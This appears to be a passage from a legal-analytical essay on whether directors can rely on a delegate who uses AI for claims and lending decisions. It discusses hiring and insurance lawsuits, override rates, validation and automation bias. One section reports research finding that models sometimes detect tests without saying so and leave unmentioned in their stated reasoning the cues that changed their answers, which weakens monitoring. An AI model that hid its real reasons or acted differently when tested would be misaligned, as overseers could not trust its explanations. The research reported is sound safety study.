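In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed the case to proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII* explains that Lin drew on a 1984 appeal ruling that an agent can be liable in its own right if an employer delegates to it functions that employers traditionally exercise. The crucial point, quoted by the law firm Seyfarth, was that the software, as alleged, was "not simply implementing in a rote way the criteria that employers set forth" but took part in deciding by recommending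 some candidates and rejecting others. Midpage's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* records that Lin dismissed other claims, including intentional discrimination.

The case has since grown. In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join a collective age discrimination claim. Akin's *District Court Grants Preliminary Certification of Collective Action for Discrimination Claim* reports that she did so because the plaintiffs had substantially alleged a unified policy of using Workday's AI to score, sort, rank or screen applicants. Workday had told the court that employers rejected about 1.1 billion applications through its system in the relevant period, according to Labor and Employment Law Insights. In June 2026 Lin also let claims under California law proceed. Duane Morris's *The Class Action Weekly Wire* describes that ruling as treating Workday as potentially liable for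 its own conduct. In July Lin refused to let Workday immediately appeal the question of whether applicants can bring this type of age claim, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined, and to refuse to certify wider classes. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday says it "made none of the decisions" in dispute. It argues that a court could judge agency only one job at a time, because each customer chooses which features to use and how to configure them, and each employer's recruiters and managers decide whom to reject. It adds that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. Lin is due to hear both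 motions on 9 March 2027.

No court has yet found that Workday's software rejected anyone. The July 2024 ruling took the allegations as true, as rulings at that stage do, and the November filings contain only Workday's side. The comparison between employers is weaker than it sounds, because most applicants for most jobs hear nothing or get a rejection, with or without software. But Workday is probably right that the same product can assist with decisions in one office and in substance make them in another. One recruiter may read every application and ignore the ranking, while another may read only the top twenty.

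Lin's distinction between rote and participating software also helps with Bell's question. If the insurer's managers write a rule to pay every windscreen claim under $500, a program that applies it carries out their decision. A machine-learning system that works out which features of a claim justify a higher payment is doing something that nobody at the insurer has decided. Workday's tools appear to be at least partly of the second kind, since the company's own brief refers to the data used to train them. Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Denies Motion To Dismiss Artificial Intelligence Employment Discrimination Lawsuit* reports that Lin wrote that employers cannot escape liability by delegating hiring to a third party. Section 190(1) likewise begins by making directors responsible for what their delegate does.

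### The suits against Cigna and UnitedHealth

In two American health insurance cases, the complaint is that a doctor or other clinician should have made the decision but did not. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reported in March 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

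The average can be slightly misleading because the doctors signed off rejections in batches. At 1.2 seconds each, a batch of 50 takes one minute. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that 50 took about ten seconds, or a fifth of a second each. Either way, no doctor was opening patients' files. The figures came from internal Cigna documents and cover only claims that went through this process, not Cigna's handling of claims in general.

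The system, called PxDx, was a simple rule that compared the code for a test or procedure with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna would pay, and flagged any mismatch. Cigna denies that it is AI and points out that patients had already received their care when the review took place. Policyholders sued in California in *Kisting-Leung v Cigna*. In March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd dismissed part of the case but let some claims for benefits continue. Plan terms called for a medical director to determine whether treatment was medically necessary, and Drozd accepted that the plaintiffs had plausibly argued that rejection through PxDx did not satisfy those terms.

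UnitedHealth's nH Predict tool used the records of past patients to estimate how long a new patient would need care after leaving hospital. According to the complaint in *Estate of Lokken v UnitedHealth*, filed in Minnesota in 2023, the company relied on these estimates to stop paying for elderly patients' care, overriding the patients' own doctors, and disciplined employees who departed from the estimates. UnitedHealth replies that the tool only guides staff and that its physicians make the coverage decisions. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law displaced them. He allowed the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith because the insurer's policy documents had promised that clinical staff and physicians would decide.

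Both rulings came before any trial, and neither established how a particular doctor worked. They do show that a promise of a human decision can carry legal obligations that a signature may not meet. The type of system also matters. Somebody at Cigna chose the list behind PxDx and could defend it diagnosis by diagnosis, but if a doctor approves a prediction from a system like nH Predict without looking, nobody may have judged why this patient should go home on day 17.

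### Signs of a nominal decision

Review time is the easiest sign to measure, since claims software normally records when a user opens a file and when they approve it. How much time is enough depends on the claim. A second may be enough to see that a windscreen claim is for $400, but a minute is too short for anyone to assess a $900,000 injury claim with three medical reports. A short review is better evidence that the system in substance made the decision than a long review is that the manager did. The manager may spend twenty minutes on a file and still accept the system's figure because of automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows that it is wrong.

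A reviewer also needs something to compare with the output. The banks in *SCHUFA* did not have the factors behind the score, though they could have looked at an applicant's income and repayment history themselves. If the claims manager's screen shows only a name, an amount and a button, the manager has no basis for disagreeing. Opening the full file would give the manager one, even if the system remained opaque.

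Authority to depart from the output has to exist in practice. Celantano could not edit his template. The *Lokken* complaint describes a less obvious obstacle: employees were formally free to disagree but allegedly faced consequences for doing so. An insurer could also discourage disagreement by requiring a written justification only for departures, or by tying the manager's bonus to how closely settlements match the system's figures.

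It also helps to ask whose aim the decision served. A person may adopt a machine's entire plan and still be the one deciding, if the plan serves an aim they already had. That is roughly what happened in the Delaware case *Fortis v Krafton*, where a chief executive used a chatbot to work out how to get something he already wanted. The claims manager has no such aim, and contributes at most a judgement about the amount.

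None of these signs would settle the matter alone, and a judge would probably weigh them together. The directors would have good reason to keep the evidence, since they would probably have to justify their trust in the manager.

### What an override rate can prove

The remaining sign is the override rate, which is how often the human departed from the system's output. A low rate alone proves little, because an accurate system also produces one, even when a manager carefully checks 10,000 proposals. Still, the rate looks like the most objective of the signs, and *SCHUFA* depended on something close to it.

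Here are two imaginary insurers with the same rate:

| | Accurate system, careful manager | Poor system, careless manager |
|---|---|---|
| Claims settled | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong amounts the system proposed | 100 | 1,000 |
| Wrong amounts the manager corrected | 90 | 90 |
| Override rate | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Wrong amounts paid | 10 | 910 |

The careful manager caught 90% of the errors and the careless one caught 9%, but a court that saw only the override rate could not tell them apart. In general, if the system errs in a share *e* of cases, and the reviewer catches a share *d* of the errors and wrongly changes a share *f* of the correct outputs, the override rate is *ed* + (1 − *e*)*f*. A court cannot work out *e*, *d* and *f* from that rate alone.

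A high rate does not prove good judgement either, since *f* may account for most of it. A manager who habitually changed one correct amount in ten would look very independent but make the settlements worse.

Interpreting the rate requires knowing how often the system is wrong. Validation, or testing the system on cases with known answers, can provide an estimate. The insurer can also add deliberately wrong amounts to the manager's queue (and stop them before payment) to see how many the manager catches. Or it can ask the manager to value a random sample of claims before seeing the system's figures. If the manager's own valuations differ substantially from the system's in one claim out of five, but the manager changes only one figure in a thousand in ordinary work, the manager's own view hardly ever affects the settlement.

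An override rate of zero over many thousands of varied claims is stronger evidence that the system is in substance making the decisions, though it is still not conclusive. Even a good system will occasionally receive a claim with a typing error, and one would expect an attentive person to have stopped at least one claim.

Reversals on appeal have a similar weakness. The *Lokken* plaintiffs allege that about 90% of appealed denials were reversed, and that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. If 0.2% of 100,000 denials were appealed, the insurer would have reversed 180 out of 200, and nobody would know much about the other 99,800. Patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so 90% would overestimate the overall error rate. But many of these patients are old and ill and may give up on a good case. The 90% figure is a reason to investigate, but it does not show what share of all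 denials were wrong.

### Decisions about the system and decisions about each case

If we judged only by individual outputs, we would treat too many decisions as the system's. Suppose the claims manager tried the system on 5,000 old claims, found that it did better than the staff on those under $20,000, let it settle those automatically, and now checks a sample every week. The manager decides almost nothing about any single small claim, but has made a real decision about how the company settles them. Kerr J observed in *Pintarich* that automated share trading is at the heart of international commerce. It would be strange to conclude that the head of trading at a firm had abdicated just because nobody there considers each order.

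So the terms of the delegation matter. If the board gave the manager power to run the claims department, designing and supervising an automated process may be a proper use of that power. If the board resolved that the manager must assess each claim on its merits, relying on such a process may not be proper, just as a plan that promises a medical director's determination may require a medical director to actually make it. Boards seldom draft delegations with this in mind, and many existing ones probably don't address it.

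The directors' role in the arrangement also matters. If they approve a staffing plan under which one manager signs 2,000 settlements in a 40-hour week, they have allowed 72 seconds for each, and if the claims are at all complicated they can hardly say that they delegated the valuations to the manager's judgement. A court could reasonably treat that as, in substance, a delegation to the system. The case is different if the manager had ample time, used it well for years, and then began approving the system's figures without checking them or telling anyone. In that case the board delegated to a person, and it would be odd if a valid delegation became invalid without the directors doing anything. Section 190(2) fits this situation better, because it would protect the directors only while they still had reasonable grounds for trusting the manager.

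## What a human overseer can learn about an AI system

The directors' grounds for trusting a claims manager depend partly on what the manager knows about the system. The law cannot sensibly require the manager to know what even the system's developers don't, but a manager can find out how often the system errs, and on which claims, without understanding how it works inside.

### Tracing an answer through the system

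Interpretability research tries to work out what an AI model is doing from the numbers it computes internally. The interpretability team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into intelligible parts and describing how the parts interact. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that over the past year the team has shifted towards work that could help with safety now or within 6 to 18 months. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team described a similar move away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

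*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one of Anthropic's newer methods, which translates a model's internal activity into English. The method trains two copies of a language model together. The first copy describes a snapshot of the internal activity in words, and the second tries to rebuild the snapshot from those words alone. If the rebuilt snapshot is close to the original, the description must have carried information about it. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, this method found cases where the model treated a situation as a test without having written that it did. Lindsey's team uses monitors based on such tools but does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

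An overseer will often want to know whether the answer would have changed if some fact had been different. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether interpretability tools help with that. AI agents received a model's response and a proposed edit to the prompt, and had to predict whether the edit would change the model's behaviour. Agents that could also use one of three tools, including the translation method, did no better than agents that only read the transcript. The translations usually mentioned both the edited fact and the behaviour, but when the fact did affect the behaviour, they stated the connection only 0.6% of the time. The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier experiments in which researchers deliberately trained a model to misbehave, but an insurer is more likely to face ordinary, unintended mistakes.

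In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues for a more hopeful working hypothesis, that researchers can now understand most individual neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Even if this is right, knowing what each neuron responds to would not explain to the claims manager why the system valued a whiplash claim at $38,000. Most customers also cannot inspect a vendor's model.

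### Whether a system's stated reasons are the real ones

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, a practice called chain of thought. This text may not accurately explain the answer. Researchers can test it by planting something they know will influence the answer and checking whether the reasoning mentions it.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested whether 12 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) acknowledge in their reasoning the hints that change their answers. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions once without a hint and once with each of six hints pointing to the same wrong answer. One hint cited the opinion of a Stanford professor. In 10,276 of the 41,832 runs, the model switched to the hinted answer, and its reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. When the hint was that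 the model had given this answer in an earlier conversation, the rate was only 35.5%.

These figures depend a good deal on the method. When Young graded the same responses another way, the overall rate was 82.6%. Earlier researchers had found a rate of 39% for DeepSeek-R1, while Young found 74.8%, perhaps partly because Young's hints were more explicit. But by any of these figures, someone who relied on the written reasoning would often miss what had changed the answer.

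Many users see only the final answer and whatever explanation comes with it. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched the reasoning and the final answer separately for words connected with the hint, in 10,506 cases where a model had followed one:

| Where the hint appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| In both the reasoning and the answer | 32.4% |
| Only in the reasoning | 55.4% |
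| Only in the answer | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

A keyword search misses paraphrases, so the shares are approximate. They still suggest that a manager should ask the vendor for the full reasoning, if the system produces any.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) used tasks closer to the insurer's than an exam question with a planted hint: seven models decided whom to interview for a job, whom to lend to and whom to admit to university. The researchers produced pairs of applications that differed in one attribute, and looked for attributes that shifted the decisions but seldom appeared in the models' reasoning. In the loan task, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often. When the religious detail reversed a decision, it appeared in the reasoning only 12.4% of the time. In one pair with identical finances,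 the model's stated reason for rejecting one applicant was that the debt-to-income ratio was an insurmountable concern, and its stated reason for approving the other was that good credit outweighed the same ratio. A loan officer who read only one of these explanations would probably have found it sensible.

The models in these experiments are no longer the newest, and the problem may be getting worse. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK government's AI Security Institute says in its *Technical primer* (2026) that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers don't understand their limits well.

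### Error rates from validation

Validation requires no access to the system's reasoning. The claims manager could take a random sample of 5,000 old claims that the system has never processed, run them through it, and compare its figures with the correct amounts. If it gets 250 wrong, or 5%, the true error rate for similar claims is probably between 4.4% and 5.6%.

The average can hide large differences between types of claim. The same 250 errors might break down like this (the numbers are invented, and the ranges are 95% confidence intervals):

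| Type of claim | Tested | Wrong | Error rate | Likely range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor damage | 4,000 | 80 | 2% | 1.6–2.5% |
| Theft and fire | 960 | 160 | 17% | 14–19% |
| Injury over $500,000 | 40 | 10 | 25% | 14–40% |

The manager knows least about the large injury claims, where mistakes cost the most. Testing additional minor claims would improve the estimate of the system's average accuracy but wouldn't show how it handles the large ones. For that, the manager would need to collect large injury claims from earlier years. The manager should also record the size of each error, since an error of $500 matters much less than one of $500,000.

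The right amounts are also harder to establish than they might seem. The old settlements show what the staff paid, and the staff made mistakes too. Even in MMLU, a standard exam for AI models that Young used, about 6.7% of the answers in the key are wrong. If the insurer trained the system on its own past settlements, the system may have learned to repeat the staff's errors, and a comparison with other past settlements would count those errors as correct. Two experienced assessors could value a sample afresh, each without seeing the old figure or the other's.

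Test results may not carry over to real use, because new claims may differ from the tested ones and a model may behave differently when it detects a test.

### Changing one fact at a time

Nobody can reliably trace why an AI system gave an answer, but a user can often find out what would change it. Karvonen and colleagues describe a case in which Google's Gemma 3 27B, when explaining a short piece of computer code, misstated the range of numbers the code could produce in 26 out of 30 responses. The error came largely from the names of two parameters, "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", which didn't change what the code did, the error appeared in only 1 out of 30 responses.

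An AI agent ran this investigation and thousands of others, typically with 5 to 15 edits each, for about $1 to $2 per investigation. An insurer could do the same with the $38,000 whiplash claim. It could change the claimant's suburb, age or lawyer, rerun the claim several times with each change, and see whether the figure changes. If changing only the suburb adds $6,000, the manager has found an important influence on the figure that the system's own explanation might not include.

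The method works only if the user can rerun the system on altered cases, and it tests only the facts that somebody thinks to change. It is easy to change two things at once by accident, since a new suburb may imply a different hospital. An effect on one claim may not extend to others. Arcuschin and colleagues dealt with some of these problems by having a language model suggest attributes and testing each one on hundreds or thousands of applications. They also set a stricter statistical threshold the more attributes they tested, because testing a hundred attributes will produce a few apparent effects by chance.

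### New versions and records of use

An error rate applies only to the version of the system that was tested. If the vendor changes the model, the manager can rerun the same 5,000 claims, and should compare the individual errors as well as the total. Both versions might get 250 claims wrong, but if 150 of the new version's errors are on claims that the old one got right, the staff will be checking for the old version's mistakes and could miss the new ones. Withholding the test claims from the vendor helps, because the vendor might otherwise use them for training.

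The user of an online service may not know that the model version has changed. Young, for example, lists a possible update to the hosted DeepSeek-R1 model among the reasons for the difference from the earlier result. The claims manager can ask the vendor to identify the version that produced each output and to give notice of changes.

Logs show what has happened since the test. A useful log records the system's input, its version, the figure it proposed, what the reviewer changed and what the insurer finally paid. The manager can then have someone revalue a random sample of claims every month and check whether new claims still resemble those in the test. Complaints are a poor substitute because people complain when the insurer pays too little but rarely when it pays too much, so a system that overpaid one claimant in ten could run for years without many complaints.

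### How well professionals catch a system's errors

If a system errs on 5% of claims, much depends on whether the person reviewing them notices the errors. The evidence on this comes mostly from medicine. In a 2023 experiment that *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were misled less often, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

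The effect was much smaller in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in which pathology experts judged whether a measurement on a tissue sample was above or below 25%, first alone and then with AI advice. In 560 assessments with advice, they switched to the system's answer 67 times. They corrected an error in 29 of those cases and abandoned a correct judgement in the other 38, which were about 7% of all assessments. Time pressure did not make them abandon correct judgements more often, but it made the resulting errors larger.

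Dratsch and colleagues counted only cases where the suggestion was wrong, while the 7% is a share of all assessments, so the two results are not directly comparable. The setting probably matters too. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine experiments and none in four. All four that showed no bias used experts doing realistic tasks, and the experiments that found bias under similar conditions found much weaker evidence of it. Many of the others paid members of the public to do unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend, and these participants had little reason to take care.

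The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants checked an AI system's suggestions on a data-labelling task. They corrected fewer errors when corrections took extra work or when they viewed AI more favourably. The effect of extra work supports the earlier worry about requiring a written justification only when someone departs from the system's figure.

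*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. This fits the loan decisions above, where a plausible explanation accompanied both outcomes.

People can also trust a system too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) asked cadets at the US Military Academy and members of the public to identify aircraft with the help of advice. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. A randomised trial in ordinary medical practice, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, found no detectable difference between the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help and the notes of doctors who did not. The researchers take this as evidence that the doctors did not simply copy the chatbot,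 but some may equally have ignored it. The comparison also does not show how the doctors would have responded to a wrong suggestion.

### Systems that outperform their reviewers

A reviewer may be attentive but less accurate than the system. In October 2026, Microsoft announced results showing such a gap in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), alongside a paper in *Science*. Its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases in which they could ask for more information and order tests before making a diagnosis.

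| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% with reference materials, 22% without |
| More typical emergency department cases | 80% | 47% |

EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the physicians worked individually and that the comparison excluded teams of specialists, who might have done considerably better on the hard cases. The study did not measure outcomes for real patients. Microsoft plans a hospital study in Boston that will compare the system's assessments with physicians' independent ones.

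The study compared physicians with the system but did not test physicians reviewing its diagnoses. An older randomised trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), did test physicians working with a language model. It gave 50 physicians up to six written cases and an hour to work on them. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that this half had a median score of 76%, against 74% for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, so most of its advantage was lost when physicians worked with it.

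Better training or a better way of working together may change this. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a later trial in which GPT-4 did improve physicians' performance, and work suggesting larger gains when physicians learn how to use AI.

### When review adds accuracy and when it removes it

Human review adds accuracy if it corrects more errors than it introduces. In the notation used for the override rate (*e* for the system's error rate, *d* for the share of errors caught and *f* for the share of correct outputs spoiled), the share of wrong decisions after review is *e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*. This is lower than *e* only if

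*d*/*f* > (1 − *e*)/*e*.

If the system is right 83% of the time, *e* is 0.17 and the right-hand side is about 4.9, so the reviewer must be roughly five times as likely to correct a wrong diagnosis as to make a right one wrong.

Suppose that, of 100 hard cases like Microsoft's, the system diagnoses 83 correctly and a physician working alone diagnoses 36 correctly. If the physician always substitutes their own diagnosis, only 36 patients get the right diagnosis. Overruling the system just because the two disagree is nearly always a bad policy here, because when exactly one of them is right, it is the system at least 79% of the time. But a physician who intervenes rarely, correcting 5 of the system's 17 errors and spoiling 2 of its 83 correct diagnoses, would raise the total to 86.

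A reviewer who is less accurate than the system can still improve the result, but needs some way of telling which disagreements to act on. One good reason to intervene is information that the system never received. A claims manager, for example, may have spoken to the claimant, or may know that the repairer who sent the invoice is under investigation for fraud. A reviewer can also spot some errors without being able to work out the right answer, such as a misplaced decimal point that turns $4,000 into $40,000. A reviewer who has only the same file as the system, and a vague sense that the figure looks high, is more likely to do harm by intervening.

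A manager who doubts the figure can send the claim to a specialist rather than accept the figure or replace it. With a large injury claim, the manager may notice that the figure is wrong without knowing the right one, as a physician may with a diagnosis. Referring doubtful cases lets the insurer act on the manager's suspicion without relying on the manager's own estimate.

Review is therefore also worth more for some claims than for others. In the invented test results above, the system errs on 2% of minor damage claims, so a reviewer would have to be at least 49 times as likely to correct a wrong figure as to spoil a right one to avoid adding more errors than they remove. For large injury claims, where the system errs in about 25% of cases, three times as likely is enough. A manager who spends a minute on every claim is probably wasting most of that time, and would do better to check a sample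 of the minor claims and study the large ones carefully.

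## What makes a delegate competent when an AI system does the work

Suppose the insurer's claims manager checks nothing. The manager has valued claims well for twenty years but has never tested the system and does not know how often it errs. Section 190(2) protects the directors only if they reasonably believed that the manager was "reliable and competent in relation to the power delegated". Bell asks whether this means competent at the delegated task, at using AI, or both. Bell does not answer the question, and no Australian court appears to have done so.

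### Three readings of "reliable and competent"

| Reading | What the board must believe about the claims manager | What could support the belief |
|---|---|---|
| Competent at the task | The manager can value and settle claims | Qualifications, experience, audits of past settlements |
| Competent at using AI | The manager can tell when to trust the system's figures | Test results for each type of claim, the manager's record of catching planted errors |
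| Both | The manager can value a claim unaided and knows which claims the system tends to get wrong | All of the above, and a sample of claims that the manager valued before seeing the system's figure |

The wording of the Act best fits competence at the task, because the board delegated the power to settle claims, whatever software the manager uses. The history of the phrase supports the same reading. Byrne recounts that Australian legislation first recognised directors' need to trust others in a 1993 defence for directors of companies that traded while insolvent. The director had to have given a competent and reliable person the job of monitoring solvency, and it had to be reasonable to believe that the person was doing it. The general rules in sections 189 and 190 followed in 1999.

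The insurer's directors would struggle with the second part of the 1993 defence. A manager who knows how to value a claim but only clicks "approve" has the skill and isn't using it. Section 190(2) doesn't separately require the delegate to be doing the job, but the word "reliable" can have the same effect if competence means having an ability and reliability means applying it consistently. So even if the legal test is only about the task, the directors cannot rely on the manager's twenty years of experience if they know that the manager has stopped valuing claims.

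Competence at using AI makes little sense as the only requirement, because the board could then delegate injury claims to a data scientist who knows the system's error rates but has never valued an injury. Discussing the rules on reliance, the law firm Corrs Chambers Westgarth (2019) noted that an expert in applying AI may not be an expert in the subject. The firm thought the Act seems to call for expertise in the subject, so section 189 would protect directors only if the adviser had applied that expertise to the system's output before advising them.

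The law will probably come to require both. Bell says the director's belief under section 189 may need to extend to "competence in the responsible use of AI", and the law firm Lander & Rogers' *AI at the board table* raises the same possibility for delegation. On Bell's account, directors would have to justify their trust in light of what people now know about AI, including its bias and its tendency to flatter users and invent facts. How much they must show would depend on the decision and the system, for example whether the system draws only on a closed and carefully curated database.

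Corrs Chambers Westgarth went further and suggested that directors would have to satisfy themselves that the AI itself was reliable and competent. That requirement is hard to derive from a section that mentions only the delegate. It may not matter much in practice, because a manager who knew how to use the system would have found out whether it worked.

A harder problem is that the board may not be able to judge any of this. Bell quotes an April 2026 letter in which the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, warned that many boards are still developing the technical literacy to challenge management on AI. Directors who cannot understand a test report are badly placed to decide whether the claims manager can, and may need outside advice. Few managers have both skills. But section 190 does not require the delegate to work alone, and a good claims manager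 who has a statistician test the system and acts on the results is plausibly competent in both senses.

### Whether competence requires understanding how the system works

There is a good argument that an AI system can be a competent delegate even if nobody can trace its reasoning. Human experts cannot trace their own reasoning either, and we trust them on their record. In an experiment that the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but 40% of shoppers chose the one on the far right and only 12% the one on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and when asked, nearly all denied that it had affected their choice. Nobody would call the insurer's directors careless for trusting a claims manager for twenty years without knowing what went on in the manager's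 head.

The argument is stronger for a system than for a person, because a system can have a much better record. The insurer can run 5,000 old claims through it before it settles a real one. No claims manager has sat such a test, and nobody rechecked most of the manager's past settlements. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, psychologists who had long disagreed about expert intuition, concluded in 2009 that it deserves trust when the field is regular enough to learn and the expert has had good feedback. An expert's confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. Neither condition requires anyone to know how the expert reaches a judgment, and there is no obvious reason to demand more of a machine.

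One reply is that experts can answer questions. A board can ask an actuary which assumption is the shakiest, or what happens if medical costs rise by two percentage points more than expected, and a candid actuary will sometimes say "I haven't seen a portfolio like this before." A chatbot will answer too, but the experiments on stated reasoning suggest that it will often leave out what influenced its figure. The stockings experiment suggests that people do this as well. The actuary's answers are therefore useful to the board mainly as claims that other people can check, rather than as an accurate report of the actuary's thinking.

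A user can get some of the same information from a system by changing one fact and running the case again, but someone has to know which facts should matter. For a whiplash claim, that requires knowledge of whiplash claims. This supports requiring competence at the task as well as with AI, but it does not show that the manager must understand the system's internal workings.

Experts, unlike software, face sanctions, which give them a reason to double-check and to turn down work outside their field. This matters less when the system has been tested on a large and representative set of claims, because an error rate of, say, 2% already includes every mistake that a more careful worker would have avoided. It matters most where tests provide little evidence, as with the insurer's few very large injury claims. For those claims, the board has good reason to want a person who would answer for the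 result.

The most serious reply is that an AI system can repeat the same error across every claim. Suppose twenty adjusters each settle 500 claims a year. If one of them habitually forgets future medical costs, the error affects at most 500 claims, and the other nineteen adjusters' higher figures may reveal it. A system with the same flaw will apply it to all 10,000 claims, and there will be no other adjusters' figures to compare with its own.

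The average error rate doesn't capture this risk. If each of *N* claims has a probability *p* of being wrong, and the errors in any two claims have a correlation of *ρ*, the variance of the total number of errors is

*Np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*].

With 10,000 claims and an error rate of 2%, the expected number of errors is 200, whether or not the errors are correlated. If they are independent, the standard deviation is 14, so the total will usually be close to 200. A correlation of only 0.01 raises the standard deviation to about 141, and 400 errors would then not be very surprising.

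Bell cited the UK Post Office's Horizon accounting system and Australia's robodebt scheme as cautionary examples of automated failure, according to the New Zealand law firm Simpson Grierson. Robodebt calculated welfare debts by spreading a person's annual income evenly across the year, which was wrong for anyone with irregular earnings. The government used it to claim unlawful debts from more than 400,000 people. Neither case involved modern AI, and robodebt's formula was simple enough for anyone to follow. Even when people can understand a system, its errors can keep repeating if nobody with authority looks at them.

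A flaw repeated across thousands of cases is also easier to find than thousands of unrelated slips, and one correction fixes it everywhere. Human adjusters may share a flaw too if they all learned from the same manual. But the argument from human opacity works only if the record is detailed enough to reveal a repeated error, and an average usually isn't.

### A loan model that errs in 2% of cases

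Take a lender whose board has delegated lending decisions to a credit manager. The manager uses an opaque system that decides 10,000 applications a year and gets 2% of them wrong. One group consists of 500 people who moved to the country recently and have short credit histories. (All the figures are invented.)

| Applicants | Applications | Wrong decisions | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent arrivals | 500 | 60 | 12% |
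| Everyone else | 9,500 | 140 | 1.5% |
| All | 10,000 | 200 | 2% |

Recent arrivals make up 5% of the applicants but receive 30% of the errors, so their error rate is about eight times everybody else's. A manager who knows only the average could truthfully tell the board that the system is right 98% of the time without knowing about this disparity.

An ordinary audit might not reveal a higher error rate among recent arrivals. A random sample of 500 applications would contain about 25 from recent arrivals and about 10 errors, of which perhaps 3 would involve recent arrivals. Three errors in 25 is compatible with a true rate between 4% and 30%, and an auditor who wasn't looking for a pattern would probably not see one. If the manager sampled 250 applications from recent arrivals instead, there would be about 30 errors, and the likely range would narrow to between 9% and 17%.

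In lending, wrongful refusals also normally go unnoticed. The lender finds out about a bad loan when the borrower stops paying, but when the system refuses someone who would have repaid, there is no loan to watch. If most of the 60 errors are wrongful refusals, the lender's own records will make the system look much better than it is. To find these errors, the manager could approve a small random share of the applications that the system rejects, or check how rejected applicants repaid loans from other lenders.

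An experienced lender would be competent at the task and would know that people with short credit histories, such as recent arrivals, are hard to assess. But the lender could still miss a problem with how the system assesses them, because finding it also requires knowing how many of them to test. A statistician would know that, but one who knew nothing about lending might not think of testing recent arrivals. A board could learn a good deal about the manager's competence by asking which applicants the system serves worst and how the manager knows.

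A board cannot expect a manager to check every group, because 10,000 applicants form thousands of possible groups, some of which will have high error rates by chance. A manager who checks the groups that experience and discrimination law suggest but misses an obscure one has not been incompetent. Missing a high error rate among recent arrivals would be much harder to excuse.

### "At all times" and a change of model

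Besides the competence test, section 190(2)(a) requires the directors to have reasonable grounds "at all times" for believing that the delegate will respect directors' duties, including the duty of care. Bell cites a 2020 judgment in which Thawley J held that the company's circumstances, which help set the standard of care, include any actual or potential breach of the law by the company. If the loan system's errors amount to unlawful discrimination, a credit manager who lets them continue may be breaching the duty of care.

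Suppose the vendor then replaces the model. The new version makes 180 errors in 10,000 cases, so the average error rate falls from 2% to 1.8%, and the vendor can honestly announce an upgrade. But 90 of those errors fall on the 500 recent arrivals, whose error rate rises from 12% to 18%. The rate for everyone else falls below 1%.

If the directors' belief rested on the test report for the old version, it now rests on evidence about a system the company no longer uses. The section doesn't require their protection to end on the day of the change, although "at all times", taken literally, might have that harsh result even if they could not have known about the change. The belief is about what the delegate will do, and the directors may have grounds for it that still hold when the model changes. For example, the credit manager might retest every new version on the groups that the old one handled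 badly before using it to make decisions. A board that knows about this routine, and has some evidence that the manager follows it, has better grounds than a board that has only an excellent test score from last year.

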